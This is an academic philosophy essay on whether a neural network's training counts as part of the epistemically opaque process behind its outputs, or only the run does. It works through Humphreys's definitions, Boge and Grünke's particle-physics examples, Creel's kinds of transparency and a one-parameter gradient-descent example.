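# Whether training is part of the process that makes a learned model opaque

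## What opacity means and which process is in question

In the philosophy of science, a process is called epistemically opaque to a person who has its result but does not know everything that matters about how that result came about. Philosophers first applied the term to computer simulations, programs that imitate a physical system, such as the climate or a collision of particles, by calculating its successive states. A scientist can write such a program, run it and read the result without being able to follow the calculations in between. Philosophers now also apply the term to neural networks, the programs behind most current artificial intelligence.

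A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Before the network is used, a procedure called training sets those numbers by working through examples. The numbers then stay fixed, and each use is a new calculation, called a run, from an input (such as a photograph) to an output (such as the word "cat"). Every output therefore depends on two computations, training and the run, and people who call a network opaque do not always mean the same one. They mostly share a definition of opacity but disagree about whether training is part of the process that makes a network opaque.

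### Humphreys's two definitions

The definition comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. In a passage from his 2004 book *Extending Ourselves*, quoted in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026), he called the link between the initial and final states of many simulations opaque "because most steps in the process are not open to direct inspection and verification". In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), he distinguished a weaker and a stronger sense. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not know, at t, "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". It is essentially epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all.

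A short program is opaque in the weaker sense to a student who has not yet read its code, and an afternoon's reading may remove that opacity. No amount of reading would make a simulation transparent if it takes more steps than a person could check in a lifetime. Humphreys thought that most processes in computational science are opaque to us in this stronger sense. A being with other capacities might find the same processes transparent.

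So opacity is relative to an agent and, in the weaker sense, to a time. San Pedro notes in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that one process can therefore be opaque to someone on Monday and transparent to the same person on Friday, or opaque to only one of two colleagues at the same moment. He also points out that opacity belongs to processes, so the execution of an algorithm or equation can be opaque, but not the algorithm or equation itself. A trained network stored on a disk is a file of numbers, not a process. Calling the network opaque must then be shorthand for saying that some process is opaque, without specifying which one.

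### The formal version

Boge and Grünke, in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, write the definition in logical notation. Their formula has an extra term for the agent's nature, which they admit does no real work in the weaker definition. Without it, the formula comes to this:

A process is opaque to an agent at a given time if and only if there is some information about the process that is relevant to the agent at that time and that the agent does not know at that time.

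A process p is opaque to X at time t if and only if some piece of information about p is relevant to X at t and X does not know it at t. Boge and Grünke call p essentially opaque to X if and only if there is some such piece at every time, though not necessarily the same one. They replace the condition that X cannot know all the relevant information with the condition that X never does. This is tidy, but it has the drawback that a process counts as essentially opaque even if X could master it but never tries to.

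We cannot use the formula to decide whether something is opaque until we specify which process p is. This step is easy to overlook because with a simulation the choice usually seems obvious. But the choice matters because i ranges only over information about p. Not knowing a fact outside p cannot make p opaque, however much X would like to know it. Someone who leaves training out of p can therefore agree that facts about training are interesting, or even that they bear on whether to trust the output, and still deny that not knowing them makes p opaque.

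R must also be specified, and Humphreys left this to depend on the kind of process. His example is a mathematical proof, in which one reader considers a step a relevant part of the justification and another finds it too trivial to state. Later accounts are more specific, but they differ. In *Grounds for trust* (2019), the relevant elements are the steps of the argument that justifies the result. In *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), they are whatever an agent can cite to explain another element or the overall output. Boge and Grünke count information as relevant if it helps to justify accepting the output for its intended purpose, or if it gives insight into how the process leads from input to output.

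Some of these proposals also change what counts as the process p. *Grounds for trust* treats the process as a justification rather than a mere sequence of events, so its boundaries are those of the argument someone gives for the result. Training is part of the process if it appears in that argument. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, find that the literature on simulations is similarly loose about what the process includes, with some authors counting the whole modelling process, including the choice of parameters, and others counting only the computational steps inside the simulation.

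### A run, and how training prepares it

Boge and Grünke explain a run using a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, two intermediate or "hidden" units and one output, which should be 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and a constant called a bias, and passes on the sum if it is positive or zero if it is not. The output unit computes a weighted sum of what it receives and adds its own bias. The network has nine parameters in total.

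In one setting that works, both hidden units add up the inputs, the second also subtracts 1, and the output is the first unit's value minus twice the second's. Inputs 1 and 0 give hidden values 1 and 0, so the output is 1. Inputs 1 and 1 give hidden values 2 and 1, so the output is 0. Each of these calculations is a run, and anybody who has the nine numbers can repeat it. Nobody had to train this network, because it is small enough for a person to choose the numbers.

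For larger networks nobody knows how to choose them, so engineers let a procedure search for them. They start the parameters at some initial values, often random ones, and collect examples, each consisting of an input and the output they want for it. A loss function measures how far the network's actual output lies from the wanted one. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little. Gradient descent, the usual method, moves every parameter a short way against its slope:

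new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient.

Then it does the same with the next example or small batch, often going through the whole collection many times. Boge and Grünke say that even a small network may need tens of thousands of such passes. When the loss is low enough, the engineers stop and test the network on examples not used in training.

### One parameter, two histories

All of this fits into a model with a single parameter, y = wx. Let w start at 0, let the step size be 0.5, and let the loss be half the squared error, ½(y − wx)². The slope of this loss with respect to w is −(y − wx)x, so each update is

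new w = w + 0.5 × (y − wx) × x.

There are two examples. In A, x = 1 and y = 2; in B, x = 2 and y = 2. The procedure uses each once.

| | A first, then B | B first, then A |
|---|---|---|
| Start | w = 0 | w = 0 |
| First update | A: output 0, error 2, so w = 0 + 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1 | B: output 0, error 2, so w = 0 + 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 2 |
| Second update | B: output 2, error 0, so w stays at 1 | A: output 2, error 0, so w stays at 2 |
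| Run on x = 3 | 3 | 6 |

Both columns use the same examples, starting point and rule, but in a different order, and for x = 3 one model outputs twice what the other does. This happens because no single w fits both examples (A requires w = 2 and B requires w = 1), and training on whichever comes first happens to move w to the value that fits the other exactly, so the second example doesn't change it.

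The example exaggerates the effect of order. With much smaller steps and many passes over the data, both orders would end up close to w = 1.2, the value with the lowest total loss. In large networks, different orders need not lead to the same result, because the loss can have many low points and the path affects which one the procedure reaches. Stein and Raidl describe an experiment by Bengio and colleagues (2009), who trained a network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. Showing it simple, regular shapes before more varied ones changed how well it classified new images, and the timing of the switch also had an effect. They also cite a case in which a change to one training image, too slight for a person to see, reversed the trained network's answers on 16 of 30 test images.

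### The two candidates for p

Suppose a user has the model y = wx with w = 1, knows nothing about its history, and gets the output 3 for x = 3. Is the process opaque to her?

If p is only the run, it consists of multiplying the input, 3, by the fixed parameter, 1, to get the output. The user knows all of this, so p is not opaque to her. If p also includes training, it runs from the data and the starting parameter to the final parameter, and then to the output. She doesn't know where w started, which examples were used or in what order they came. She can't work these facts out from the final parameter either, since training on A alone would also have ended at w = 1. If any of them is relevant, p is opaque to her. Whether p is opaque therefore depends on which process p refers to, even when the user, the moment and the output are the same.

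Let f(x; w) denote the run and T denote training. The short process computes f(x; w) from x and a given w. The long process computes f(x; T(w₀, D)), where w₀ is the starting parameter and D is the examples in their order. Since the run is the last stage of the long process, anything relevant and unknown about the run can also make the long process opaque, provided it is still relevant to the question about the long process.

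There are three answers to the question of which process people should mean:

- On the inclusive view, the steps of training belong to the process whose opacity is in question, and ignorance of them can make that process opaque.
- On the run-only view, that process is the algorithm as executed on an input, and training is merely how its parameters came to have their values.
- On the two-kinds view, training and run are two processes, and each can be opaque or transparent in its own right.

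Doboszewski and Elder describe opacity that arises from the complexity of the computation, and they explicitly include the training phase. They also quote Claus Beisbart and Tim Räz, who hold that humans cannot follow either the computations of training or those from input to output within a reasonable time. Stein and Raidl distinguish "prediction opacity", which concerns the patterns in the finished function, from "learning opacity", which concerns how the weights develop during training.

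Ordinary usage partly supports the run-only view. A blog post, *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, paraphrases Humphreys as speaking of an inability to survey or verify the steps "from input to output", and many people would put it that way. Greif's *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* quotes Humphreys's own 2004 account of transparency, which also concerns the process "between model inputs and outputs". But that wording is weak evidence about trained models, because it was made for simulations, which normally have no training phase to leave out.

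Humphreys's writing does not settle whether the opaque process includes training. In his 2009 description, the process leads from "the abstract model underlying the simulation" to the output. If the abstract model in our example is y = 1x, that process is just the run, but if it is y = wx with w still open, the process includes training too. His later work on neural networks goes beyond the run. According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), it mentions, among the things we do not know, relevant details of how the algorithm updates a network during training.

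On all three views, something about a large network will usually be opaque. Boge and Grünke discuss a network for particle physics with five hidden layers of 300 units each, which gives about 300⁵, or more than two trillion, routes through the layers. Nobody can survey them all, whether or not the training is included. The views differ over what a person is missing, and so over what would help. A full record of the training directly increases transparency on the inclusive view, but on the run-only view it helps only if it makes the run easier to know.

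### Belonging to the process and being unknown

How much we know about training is a separate question from whether training is part of the process that makes a model opaque. Answers to the first question look contradictory because authors have different kinds of knowledge in mind. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) argues that the trained network is opaque but the training procedure is transparent, since students in a first course often write the training algorithm themselves. Stein and Raidl maintain that even designers with full access to the training may not understand how the network learns.

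Both can be right. The students know the update rule and why it lowers the loss. They can know this without having the training history of a particular network: its starting parameters, its data and their order, the settings, and the resulting updates. Boge and Grünke claim that learning methods bring an opacity of their own, partly because these steps are absent from the final network. Even someone with the complete history may be unable to say why training went as it did, or what a different data order would have done. Stein and Raidl have this last kind of ignorance in mind.

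None of this decides whether training belongs to p. In the one-parameter example, a reader of the table knows the recipe and the history, and can see why each order ends where it does. Training is fully transparent there, yet one can still ask whether it is part of the process that yields the output 3. Someone who downloads a large network without any record of its training doesn't know its history. A defender of the run-only view can accept this and reply that the person is ignorant about a different process.

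## The case for counting training as part of the process

On the inclusive view, a person who downloads a network without its training records doesn't know part of the process that produces its output. Boge and Grünke give the most developed argument in this direction, writing about particle physics, where scientists use both enormous simulations and trained networks. They never explicitly say that training and run are one process, but they treat the steps of training as something a user would need to know and usually doesn't, which is the core of the inclusive view.

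A computer program fixes in advance how to get from each step to the next, and anyone with the code can read the rules. Boge and Grünke call this "algorithmic transparency", following the philosopher Johannes Lenhard. Neural networks have it as much as simulations do, because people wrote both the rule for running a network and the rule for training it. Boge and Grünke ask how either can still be opaque, and answer that simulations are opaque because there is too much to follow. The software that simulates collisions in ATLAS, a large detector at the CERN laboratory in Geneva, has about a million lines, and many people wrote parts of it. Networks can also be too big to follow, but Boge and Grünke think that learning adds an opacity that size alone doesn't explain.

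### A network that tunes itself

Boge and Grünke trace the extra opacity to how a network gets its parameters. The builders of a simulation keep adjusting it themselves, whereas in training researchers supply an update rule and examples and then let the procedure run on its own. They speak of the machine's "quasi-autonomy".

A single update shows how much the researchers leave to the procedure. Take the earlier network with two hidden units, but let each of them pass its weighted sum h through the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function σ(h) with values between 0 and 1. The loss is again half the squared error, ½(y − t)², where y is the output and t the wanted output. To find how the loss responds to the weight between an input x and a hidden unit, the training procedure multiplies the effects along the route from that weight to the loss:

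slope = (y − t) × v × σ(h)(1 − σ(h)) × x,

where v is the weight from the hidden unit to the output. Suppose x = 1, σ(h) = 0.5, y = 0.6 and t = 1. If v = 2, the slope is −0.4 × 2 × 0.25 × 1 = −0.2, so gradient descent raises the weight. If v = −2, and the other parameters happen to give the same output, the slope is +0.2 and the same example lowers the weight. What an example does to one parameter therefore depends on the values of the others at that moment, and those depend on all the updates before.

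Boge and Grünke conclude that nobody can work back from the final parameters to the steps that led there. They add that nobody can simply check the records either, because no researcher directed the individual steps. This second claim is too strong as stated, since a training program can save the parameters after every update, along with the examples it used, if someone is willing to pay for the storage. Such a log would show that a weight rose because this lowered the loss on certain examples. But it would not include what the change had to do with the physics, which is the kind of reason a colleague could give for a change she made by hand.

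The autonomy of training is limited to the sequence of updates. Boge and Grünke note that people usually still tune the hyperparameters, settings such as the step size that the updates don't change. Emanuele Ratti, in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, puts more emphasis on the human role: people also define the problem, prepare the data and decide how to measure success.

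### The argument in steps

Boge and Grünke base their criterion of relevance on two observations from the literature on simulations. Juan Durán pointed out that researchers care only about the limited information that counts towards justifying a result. Lenhard linked opacity to understanding, and distinguished being able to use a device to control things from having insight into it, which means being able to tell what it will do without working through it. Boge and Grünke require insight. Under their criterion, relevant information must therefore (a) justify accepting the output for an intended purpose or (b) give insight into the way from input to output.

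With this criterion, the inclusive argument runs as follows:

1. A fact is relevant to someone interested in an output if it does (a) or (b).
2. Some facts about training help to justify accepting a trained network's outputs.
3. Some facts about training give insight into how the network gets from inputs to outputs.
4. If facts about training are relevant to an output, training is an element of the process that yields it.
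5. Users of large networks do not know all the relevant facts about training.
6. So the process that yields the output is opaque to them, partly because of what they don't know about training.

Clause (a) supports premise 2 and clause (b) supports premise 3. The argument needs only one of these two premises, but it also needs premise 4, which neither clause supports.

Premise 1 also has a small gap. Boge and Grünke wrote "only", which makes meeting (a) or (b) necessary for information to be relevant, but the argument works only if meeting one of them is sufficient. They seem to accept in practice that it is sufficient, because they count an understanding of what a network undergoes in training as part of the relevant information that users lack.

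Their discussion of learning rules gives premise 2 some support. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that all classification methods have the same error rate on new cases when averaged over every possible way the data could arise. A method can do better than others on a particular task only if its built-in biases suit that task. One common bias, towards small weights, comes from weight decay, which adds λw² to the loss for each weight w, with λ a small positive number. The slope of this term is 2λw, so every update also pulls the weight towards zero, by 0.2 per cent of its value if the step size is 0.1 and λ = 0.01. The final file of parameters doesn't record which bias the engineers built in. Someone who knows which one they chose, and that it suits the task, has a further reason to accept the outputs.

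### The Higgs classifier

Boge and Grünke's main example is a study by Pierre Baldi, Peter Sadowski and Daniel Whiteson, *Searching for Exotic Particles in High-Energy Physics with Deep Learning* (2014). In one of its two test cases, networks had to identify collisions that produce a hypothetical heavy relative of the Higgs boson, which physicists found at CERN in 2012. The heavy particle would decay in stages, first producing an electrically charged Higgs and then the known Higgs, and end as two W bosons and two bottom quarks. A pair of top quarks, which involves no new physics, decays into the same four particles. Physicists call the first kind of collision signal and the second kind background. Since the end products are the same, only their energies and directions can distinguish signal from background.

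Physicists usually help a classifier by calculating promising quantities for it. The most useful is the invariant mass, which gives the mass of a particle that has decayed into two others:

m² = (E₁ + E₂)² − |p₁ + p₂|²,

where E₁ and E₂ are the energies of the two products and p₁ and p₂ their momenta, in units that set the speed of light to 1. In signal events, the mass calculated from the two bottom quarks clusters around that of the known Higgs. In background events, other combinations cluster around the mass of the top quark.

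Baldi and colleagues tested whether deep networks could do without this help. They trained shallow networks, with one hidden layer, and the deep ones mentioned earlier, with five layers of 300 units, on 2.6 million simulated collisions. Some networks received low-level quantities close to what the detector measures, such as momenta, some received the calculated masses, and some received both. The deep networks given only low-level quantities outperformed the shallow ones given both, as well as boosted decision trees, an older method that combines many simple yes-or-no splits of the data. Adding the calculated masses improved the deep networks slightly, according to Boge and Grünke, while Boge and de Regt, in *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics*, report no benefit. In either case, the deep networks had learned in training most of what physicists used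 to work out by hand.

Suppose a physicist has only the final parameters of the deep network. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, there are 360,000 weights between the hidden layers alone. She can compute the output for any collision, but she doesn't know what the training examples labelled as signal were. In the simulation that produced them, the heavy Higgs had a mass of 425 GeV and the charged one a mass of 325 GeV. If she thinks the network detects heavy Higgs bosons of any mass, she may rely on its outputs for a purpose they don't serve. This is good evidence for premise 2, but it concerns only a small part of the training history, since a short note attached to the file could give her the masses without listing any of the updates.

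She also doesn't know how the network learned to use momenta to separate the two kinds of collision so well. Boge and Grünke see this as a trade-off. The network performs better, but physicists hand over the search for connections between physical quantities and lose immediate insight into them. Testing won't restore that insight, because, as Boge and Grünke say, checks of performance can justify a network's results but give no insight into how it learned. So on their account, tests can largely address clause (a), and the case for including the updates rests mostly on clause (b), and therefore on premise 3.

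Boge and Grünke cite a 2017 experiment by Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby as evidence that insight into training is possible. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks from 50 random starting points on a task with 4,096 possible inputs and a yes-or-no answer. During training, they measured how many bits of information each hidden layer's activity carried about the input and about the correct answer. In a short early phase, the layers gained information about the answer. In a much longer later phase, they lost information about the input, apparently discarding what the answer didn't require. Boge and Grünke call this impressive but point out that it isn't a general result about deep learning.

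It is certainly insight into learning, but less clearly insight into how an input leads to an output, because one could measure the information in each layer of the finished network without having watched the training. Only the order, first fitting and then discarding, requires knowing the training history. Stein and Raidl argue that because the function that makes the predictions is a direct product of learning, progress on how networks learn will "most likely" help to explain the predictions too. That makes premise 3 plausible as a general expectation but leaves open which facts about training explain a particular output. Boge and Grünke also concede that many physicists ask instead which physical features a network uses. Boge later treated how a network learns and what it learns as separate dimensions of opacity, in *Two Dimensions of Opacity and the Deep Learning Predicament* (2021).

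### Laplace's demon

Boge and Grünke add a third grade of opacity to Humphreys's two. A process is fundamentally opaque if every agent, whatever its nature, lacks some relevant information about it at every time. Their test case is the demon that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in 1814, an intelligence to which nothing in the past or future would be uncertain. They need only a weaker version, which can learn the starting conditions of an algorithm and compute vastly faster than any human. A process that is opaque even to this demon would be a candidate for fundamental opacity.

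Given the inputs and the initial weights and biases, the demon could recompute every training update and inspect each stage the network passed through. Boge and Grünke therefore call the opacity of learning contingent, meaning that it depends on the limits of the agent. They regard the demon's powers as an extension of human ones, so they expect people to be able to do some of this by dividing the labour or using tools like the information measurements. They suspect that the physics behind a network's success, unlike its learning, may be fundamentally opaque, because no algorithm leads from the network's outputs to a theory.

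The demon also helps to show that Boge and Grünke count training as part of the process. They have it work through the training as well as the run, which makes sense only if one has to know the training steps. If only the run mattered, the demon would need just the parameters and the input.

But the demon succeeds because Boge and Grünke give it the data and the starting point. If it received only the finished file, it could not calculate which training history had taken place, even in the one-parameter model, where different histories end at w = 1. Its ignorance would still be contingent, since a record could remove it, but it would depend on what somebody had kept rather than on how fast the demon could think. Their conclusion holds for an agent that has the ingredients of the training. For people who download a model without them, greater powers of calculation might not be enough.

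### Who else includes training

Humphreys came close to this view before deep learning became common. Boge and Grünke quote a passage from his 2004 book in which he linked the opacity of neural-network models of the mind partly to "the inscrutability of the hidden units that are initially trained". As Ratti reports them, Humphreys's remarks from 2020 and 2021 go further. He speaks of "representational opacity", which on Ratti's reading covers both what a network's internal representations contain and how the network builds them, including the unknown details of updating. Humphreys gives a reason similar to Boge and Grünke's, that people design the hardware, software and architecture, but the computer constructs the details of the representations.

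Ratti objects that this matters for some purposes and not for others. In cancer research, a network that doesn't help explain the mechanism of a tumour may still be good at sorting tumours into types, because researchers can compare its classes with clinical and laboratory measurements. He argues this in detail for the content of the representations and says that the argument about how networks build them is analogous. If he is right, a fact about training can be relevant to one user of a network and irrelevant to another who uses the same output for a different purpose. Boge and Grünke's clause (a) already allows for this, since it mentions an intended purpose.

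Doboszewski and Elder explicitly include the training phase, but only in a parenthesis, and they don't argue for it there. Their case study of the Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide array of radio telescopes that produces images of black holes, supports the inclusive argument more strongly. Astronomers use simulations to model the hot plasma around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, but nobody has fully reconciled these simulations with the observations. The telescope team checked its models against eleven observational constraints, and no model satisfied all of them. Six seemed to at first, but each failed at least one when the team ran the simulations for longer.

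Doboszewski and Elder point out that a network trained on such simulations inherits their flaws. A user who had only the parameters would not know that the network was trained on these simulations, which plainly matters when deciding whether to accept its outputs. This supports premise 2 more directly than anything in the Higgs case. But Doboszewski and Elder attribute the problem to the simulations rather than to the network's opacity, and they think independent checks can establish reliability without anyone looking inside the network.

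Other authors mention training as a cause of opacity without saying that it belongs to the opaque process. In *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, Buijsman and Durán (2024) observe that the weights adjust automatically and are too many for anyone to monitor, and they conclude that the resulting models are highly opaque. A defender of the run-only view could agree, and hold that tuning that no one monitors produces a function that is hard to understand.

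### From relevance to membership

The remaining step is premise 4, which goes from "facts about training are relevant to the output" to "training is an element of the process". Boge and Grünke's criterion can't justify this step because, like the definition of opacity, it applies only once someone has chosen the process. Clause (b) has the same limitation. If the input is a collision and the output is the word "signal", training does not lie between them. Training does lie between them if the input also includes the 2.6 million examples and the starting parameters, but the criterion doesn't specify which input to use.

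Something can also be relevant to an output without being part of the process that produced it. The results on the 500,000 test collisions are relevant under clause (a) because they help to justify accepting the classifier's next output. But testing is not a stage in producing that output, since it took place after training had fixed the parameters and changed none of them.

One could repair the premise by adding a causal requirement, so that something belongs to the process if it is relevant and also helped cause the output. This would include training and exclude testing. But it would also include the program that simulated the training collisions, since its assumptions about masses are relevant and it helped shape the parameters. The measurements to which physicists fitted parts of that program would be included too. A defender of the inclusive view could accept this, but "the process"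 would then include a good deal of particle physics and be opaque to nearly everyone for reasons that have little to do with learning.

A better repair starts from how training works. Each update begins with a run of the model, and the error is then used to adjust the parameters. Boge and Grünke show this by taking a diagram of a small network and adding a loop from the output back to the parameters. A user's run is the same computation without the loop. This gives a principled reason to count training as part of the process and to exclude the collision simulator.

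Premises 2 and 3 still don't show that training and the user's run make up one process. Training may have ended years earlier on a different machine, and the run uses only the numbers it produced. Stein and Raidl accept that learning bears on prediction but treat the opacity of each separately, so one can grant both premises without accepting premise 4. Premise 4 needs the most support, but Boge and Grünke, who supply most of the material for the other premises, do not argue for it.

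## The case for counting only the model as it runs

Someone who rejects premise 4 can agree that facts about training matter to a user and still deny that training is part of the process that gives her an output. This is the run-only view. It is hard to find anyone who states it outright, so the case for it has to come from arguments made for narrower purposes.

*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* comes closest to stating this view plainly. It asks whether a mathematician can know a theorem by reason alone because a computer has output it. In 1977, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. Their program checked 1,834 graphs and ran for over a month. Nobody can read the whole proof, but Appel and Haken could have said at any moment which graph the program was on and how it was looking for a colouring, because it worked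 the way they would have. If a mathematician instead trained a network to answer the same question, and it never made a mistake on test graphs, she could still say which graph it was on, but not how it was judging that graph. The comparison is between the two programs as they run, and the opacity is in the network's run.

But the same article attributes this opacity partly to the "autonomous, error-driven" way training sets the weights. A defender of the run-only view can accept that, because a cause of opacity need not be part of what is opaque. Someone's handwriting may be bad because he once broke his wrist, but the injury isn't part of what his readers are struggling to read.

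Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) also come close to this view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to work out what the calculations inside a network do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that the reason for a model's prediction "is contained within its internal mechanisms". They contrast this with treating a network as an oracle, which leaves a user with only extrinsic reasons to believe it, such as its track record or some knowledge of its training. That puts training outside the explanation of an output. However, they are defining a field of research and take no position on which process is opaque.

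### What a full trace leaves out

Anyone who has the parameters can see everything that happens in a run. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe networks as deterministic functions whose weights researchers know and whose output they can compute for any input. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, accepts that networks are "fully transparent" in a mathematical sense. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, points out that one can always trace the path a program took. The computer's speed doesn't prevent this, because one can study the log afterwards.

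A person could do such a trace for the Higgs classifier. It has 360,000 weights between its hidden layers, so a physicist doing one multiplication per second would get through them in 100 hours. She would not have to follow each of the two trillion routes through the layers separately, because each unit adds up everything that reaches it and passes on a single number. At the end she would have proved that this network outputs "signal" for this collision. She would still not know what about the collision made the difference, and she would have to start again for the next one.

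The trace explains the output only in a thin sense. The output follows from the input and the parameters, but the same is true of every output of every network, including the wrong ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression. On their view, a good explanation is shorter than the data it covers and can be used to predict new data. A trace is longer than the output it explains and can't be used to predict anything else. It also fails Boge and Grünke's test for insight, since the physicist had to work through every step.

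Some definitions of transparency rely on tracing a model's calculations. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Creel objects that a model might have one easy path, such as one that leads straight to an error message, and be incomprehensible everywhere else. She adds that tracing a neural network's calculations doesn't show how much each unit contributed to the result or why the network classified an image correctly.

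So the physicist can have every number in the run and still find it opaque. This example doesn't mention training, so it is good evidence that the run alone is enough for opacity. A complete log of the training updates would probably not help her, though an advocate of the inclusive view might say that she lacks the training history. Every update begins with a run, so the log would be another trace, and a much longer one. If she can't learn from 360,000 multiplications which features of a collision the network responds to, it is hard to see how she could learn it from billions more. A short fact about training, such as the masses in the simulated collisions, might help her more, but she wouldn't need the updates themselves for that.

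### Creel's three kinds of transparency

Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency that help describe what the physicist is missing. *Functional* transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out. *Structural* transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. *Run* transparency is knowing how the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data. A person can have any one of these without the others. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in a balloon-borne telescope's electronics, and nobody would discover this by reading the algorithm or the code.

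In a footnote, Creel remarks that a machine learning system has at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the system learns. Applying her three kinds to both gives six things a person might know:

| Transparency | Of training | Of the finished network |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The update rule | The rule by which the network gets from inputs to outputs |
| Structural | How the training code carries out the update rule | How the weights and layers carry out the learned rule |
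| Run | The data, their order and the hardware in one training | The input and the hardware in one use |

Students who program gradient descent know the update rule and how their code carries it out. The physicist with her trace knows everything about one use of the network but doesn't know the rule it learned. Duede thinks nobody can know a deep network's learned rule, because it develops autonomously during training. This fits the run-only view, since the finished network follows the learned rule each time it runs.

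People who download a network may also lack the training data and the order in which they were used. A defender of the run-only view can treat this as a different sort of problem. Creel sets aside the opacity that arises when a company conceals information or scientists don't report their methods in enough detail, and Doboszewski and Elder distinguish restricted access to a model from the complexity of its computation. A missing training record looks like restricted access, because somebody once had the information and didn't pass it on. Restricted access isn't the only obstacle to understanding training, however, since the full history would be too long to follow even if the developers published all of it.

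Creel's use of the word "run" does not justify excluding training. In one of her examples, researchers at Google had an image network generate pictures of the things it could recognise. Its pictures of dumbbells included arms, and the researchers suspected that it had never been shown a dumbbell without someone lifting it. Creel counts this as a gain in run transparency because it revealed a feature of the training data. *Contextual Trust* (2023) reads her in the same way, and takes run transparency to involve logs of "individual training or inference runs". Still, the researchers found the fault by examining the finished network, which is where a proponent of the run-only view would look.

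### The comparison with simulations

Programmers may work on a climate model for years, but nobody counts those years as part of a run, which starts from the finished program. Training determines what a network will do, much as programming determines what a simulation will do, so it seems we should leave training out as well. This is probably the most intuitive argument for the run-only view, but it assumes that the opaque process in a simulation is just its run. But Boge and Grünke trace the opacity of simulations partly to the difficulty of choosing the best models and parameters, and people make those choices before a run starts.

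One reply is that programmers choose each part of a program for a reason and can write the reason down. Boge and Grünke describe the simulation software for the ATLAS detector. Physicists wrote it with a purpose in mind, and each part derives from some model in physics. About 250,000 lines of code are specific to the ATLAS simulations, and they come with some 70,000 lines of commentary, as well as manuals and wikis.

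The programmers had to prevent double counting. One part of the software calculates the initial collision between constituents of two protons, and another adds the shower of particles that follows. Both can produce the same final state, which would then count twice, so a procedure rejects some of the events in the overlap according to set probabilities. A newcomer reading the code may wonder why the program throws away good events, but she can look up the reason or work it out from the physics. If she finds a weight of 0.37 in the Higgs classifier, she won't find a recorded reason for it, because the update rule produced the value and nobody chose it. The most anyone could tell her is that it helped to lower the loss.

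The contrast is real, but the ATLAS software is an unusually favourable case. Even there, Boge and Grünke admit that documentation is usually sloppy and that too many people wrote the code for anyone to ask them all about it. Some of the detector models are functions with free parameters that physicists fitted to measurements, so people chose these numbers little more directly than they choose a trained network's weights. Climate models contain many "kludges", local fixes that programmers add because they make the model work, not for any theoretical reason. Creel says that kludges make it harder to know which algorithm the program actually carries out.

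Having an author doesn't guarantee that anyone knows what the code does, either. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, ran the same calculation with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB. The results differed, and comparing them revealed coding errors that other cosmologists had not noticed.

Even if every line of a simulation had a documented reason, writing the code would still not be part of the run, though the reasons would help us understand it. The ATLAS example does show a difference between leaving out programming and leaving out training. A physicist who ignores how the simulation was developed can still draw on the theory behind it, but if she ignores how a network was trained, she has only the parameters and whatever she can learn by studying them.

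### A network that nobody trained

An argument by Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen is meant to show that, as far as the run is concerned, it makes no difference how the parameters came about. Engineers often start a network's parameters at random values, and in principle these could already be the values that training would have reached. The argument goes as follows:

1. Network A reaches certain parameters by training.
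2. With some tiny probability, a random draw gives a network B, with the same architecture, exactly the same parameters. B has seen no examples at all.
3. A and B are identical, so they perform the same calculations on every input.
4. Therefore A and B are equally opaque when they run.
5. A has a training history and B has none, so the opacity of a run doesn't depend on the training history.

If each of the earlier network's nine parameters is stored as 32 binary digits and every digit is set by a coin toss, the chance of hitting one particular setting is 1 in 2²⁸⁸, or about 1 in 5 × 10⁸⁶. If the parameters could take any real value, the chance of an exact match would be zero. It is above zero only because computers store a limited number of digits, and only if the random draw covers the values that training reaches. But the argument requires only that B could exist, since B would be just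 as hard to understand as A without having been trained.

This is a serious problem for Boge and Grünke's claim that learning methods bring an opacity of their own, if they mean the opacity of the resulting run. B's run is as hard to understand as A's, even though no learning method produced B. Engineers use training to find parameters like these, but where the parameters came from doesn't change how hard it is to understand what they do.

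One might object to step 4. If we remove all 70,000 lines of comments from the ATLAS software, the program does what it did before, but a physicist will find it harder to understand. Two identical runs can therefore differ in how opaque they are to her, depending on what other information she has. In the same way, a person who has training records for A but not for B might notice that most of the dumbbells in A's training photographs had arms attached, and so work out what some of A's units respond to.

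I think the argument survives this objection, but in a weaker form. 

What she discovers about A's units is also true of B's, so there is as much to know about one run as about the other. The records make it easier to find out. Opacity in Humphreys's sense depends on what a person knows at a given time, so A's run may become transparent to her sooner than B's would have. The training history is therefore a source of knowledge about the run, as the commentary is for a simulation, and a source of knowledge about a process needn't be part of it. Søgaard avoids the objection because he defines the opacity of a run by what experts can say "upon inspection" of the network.

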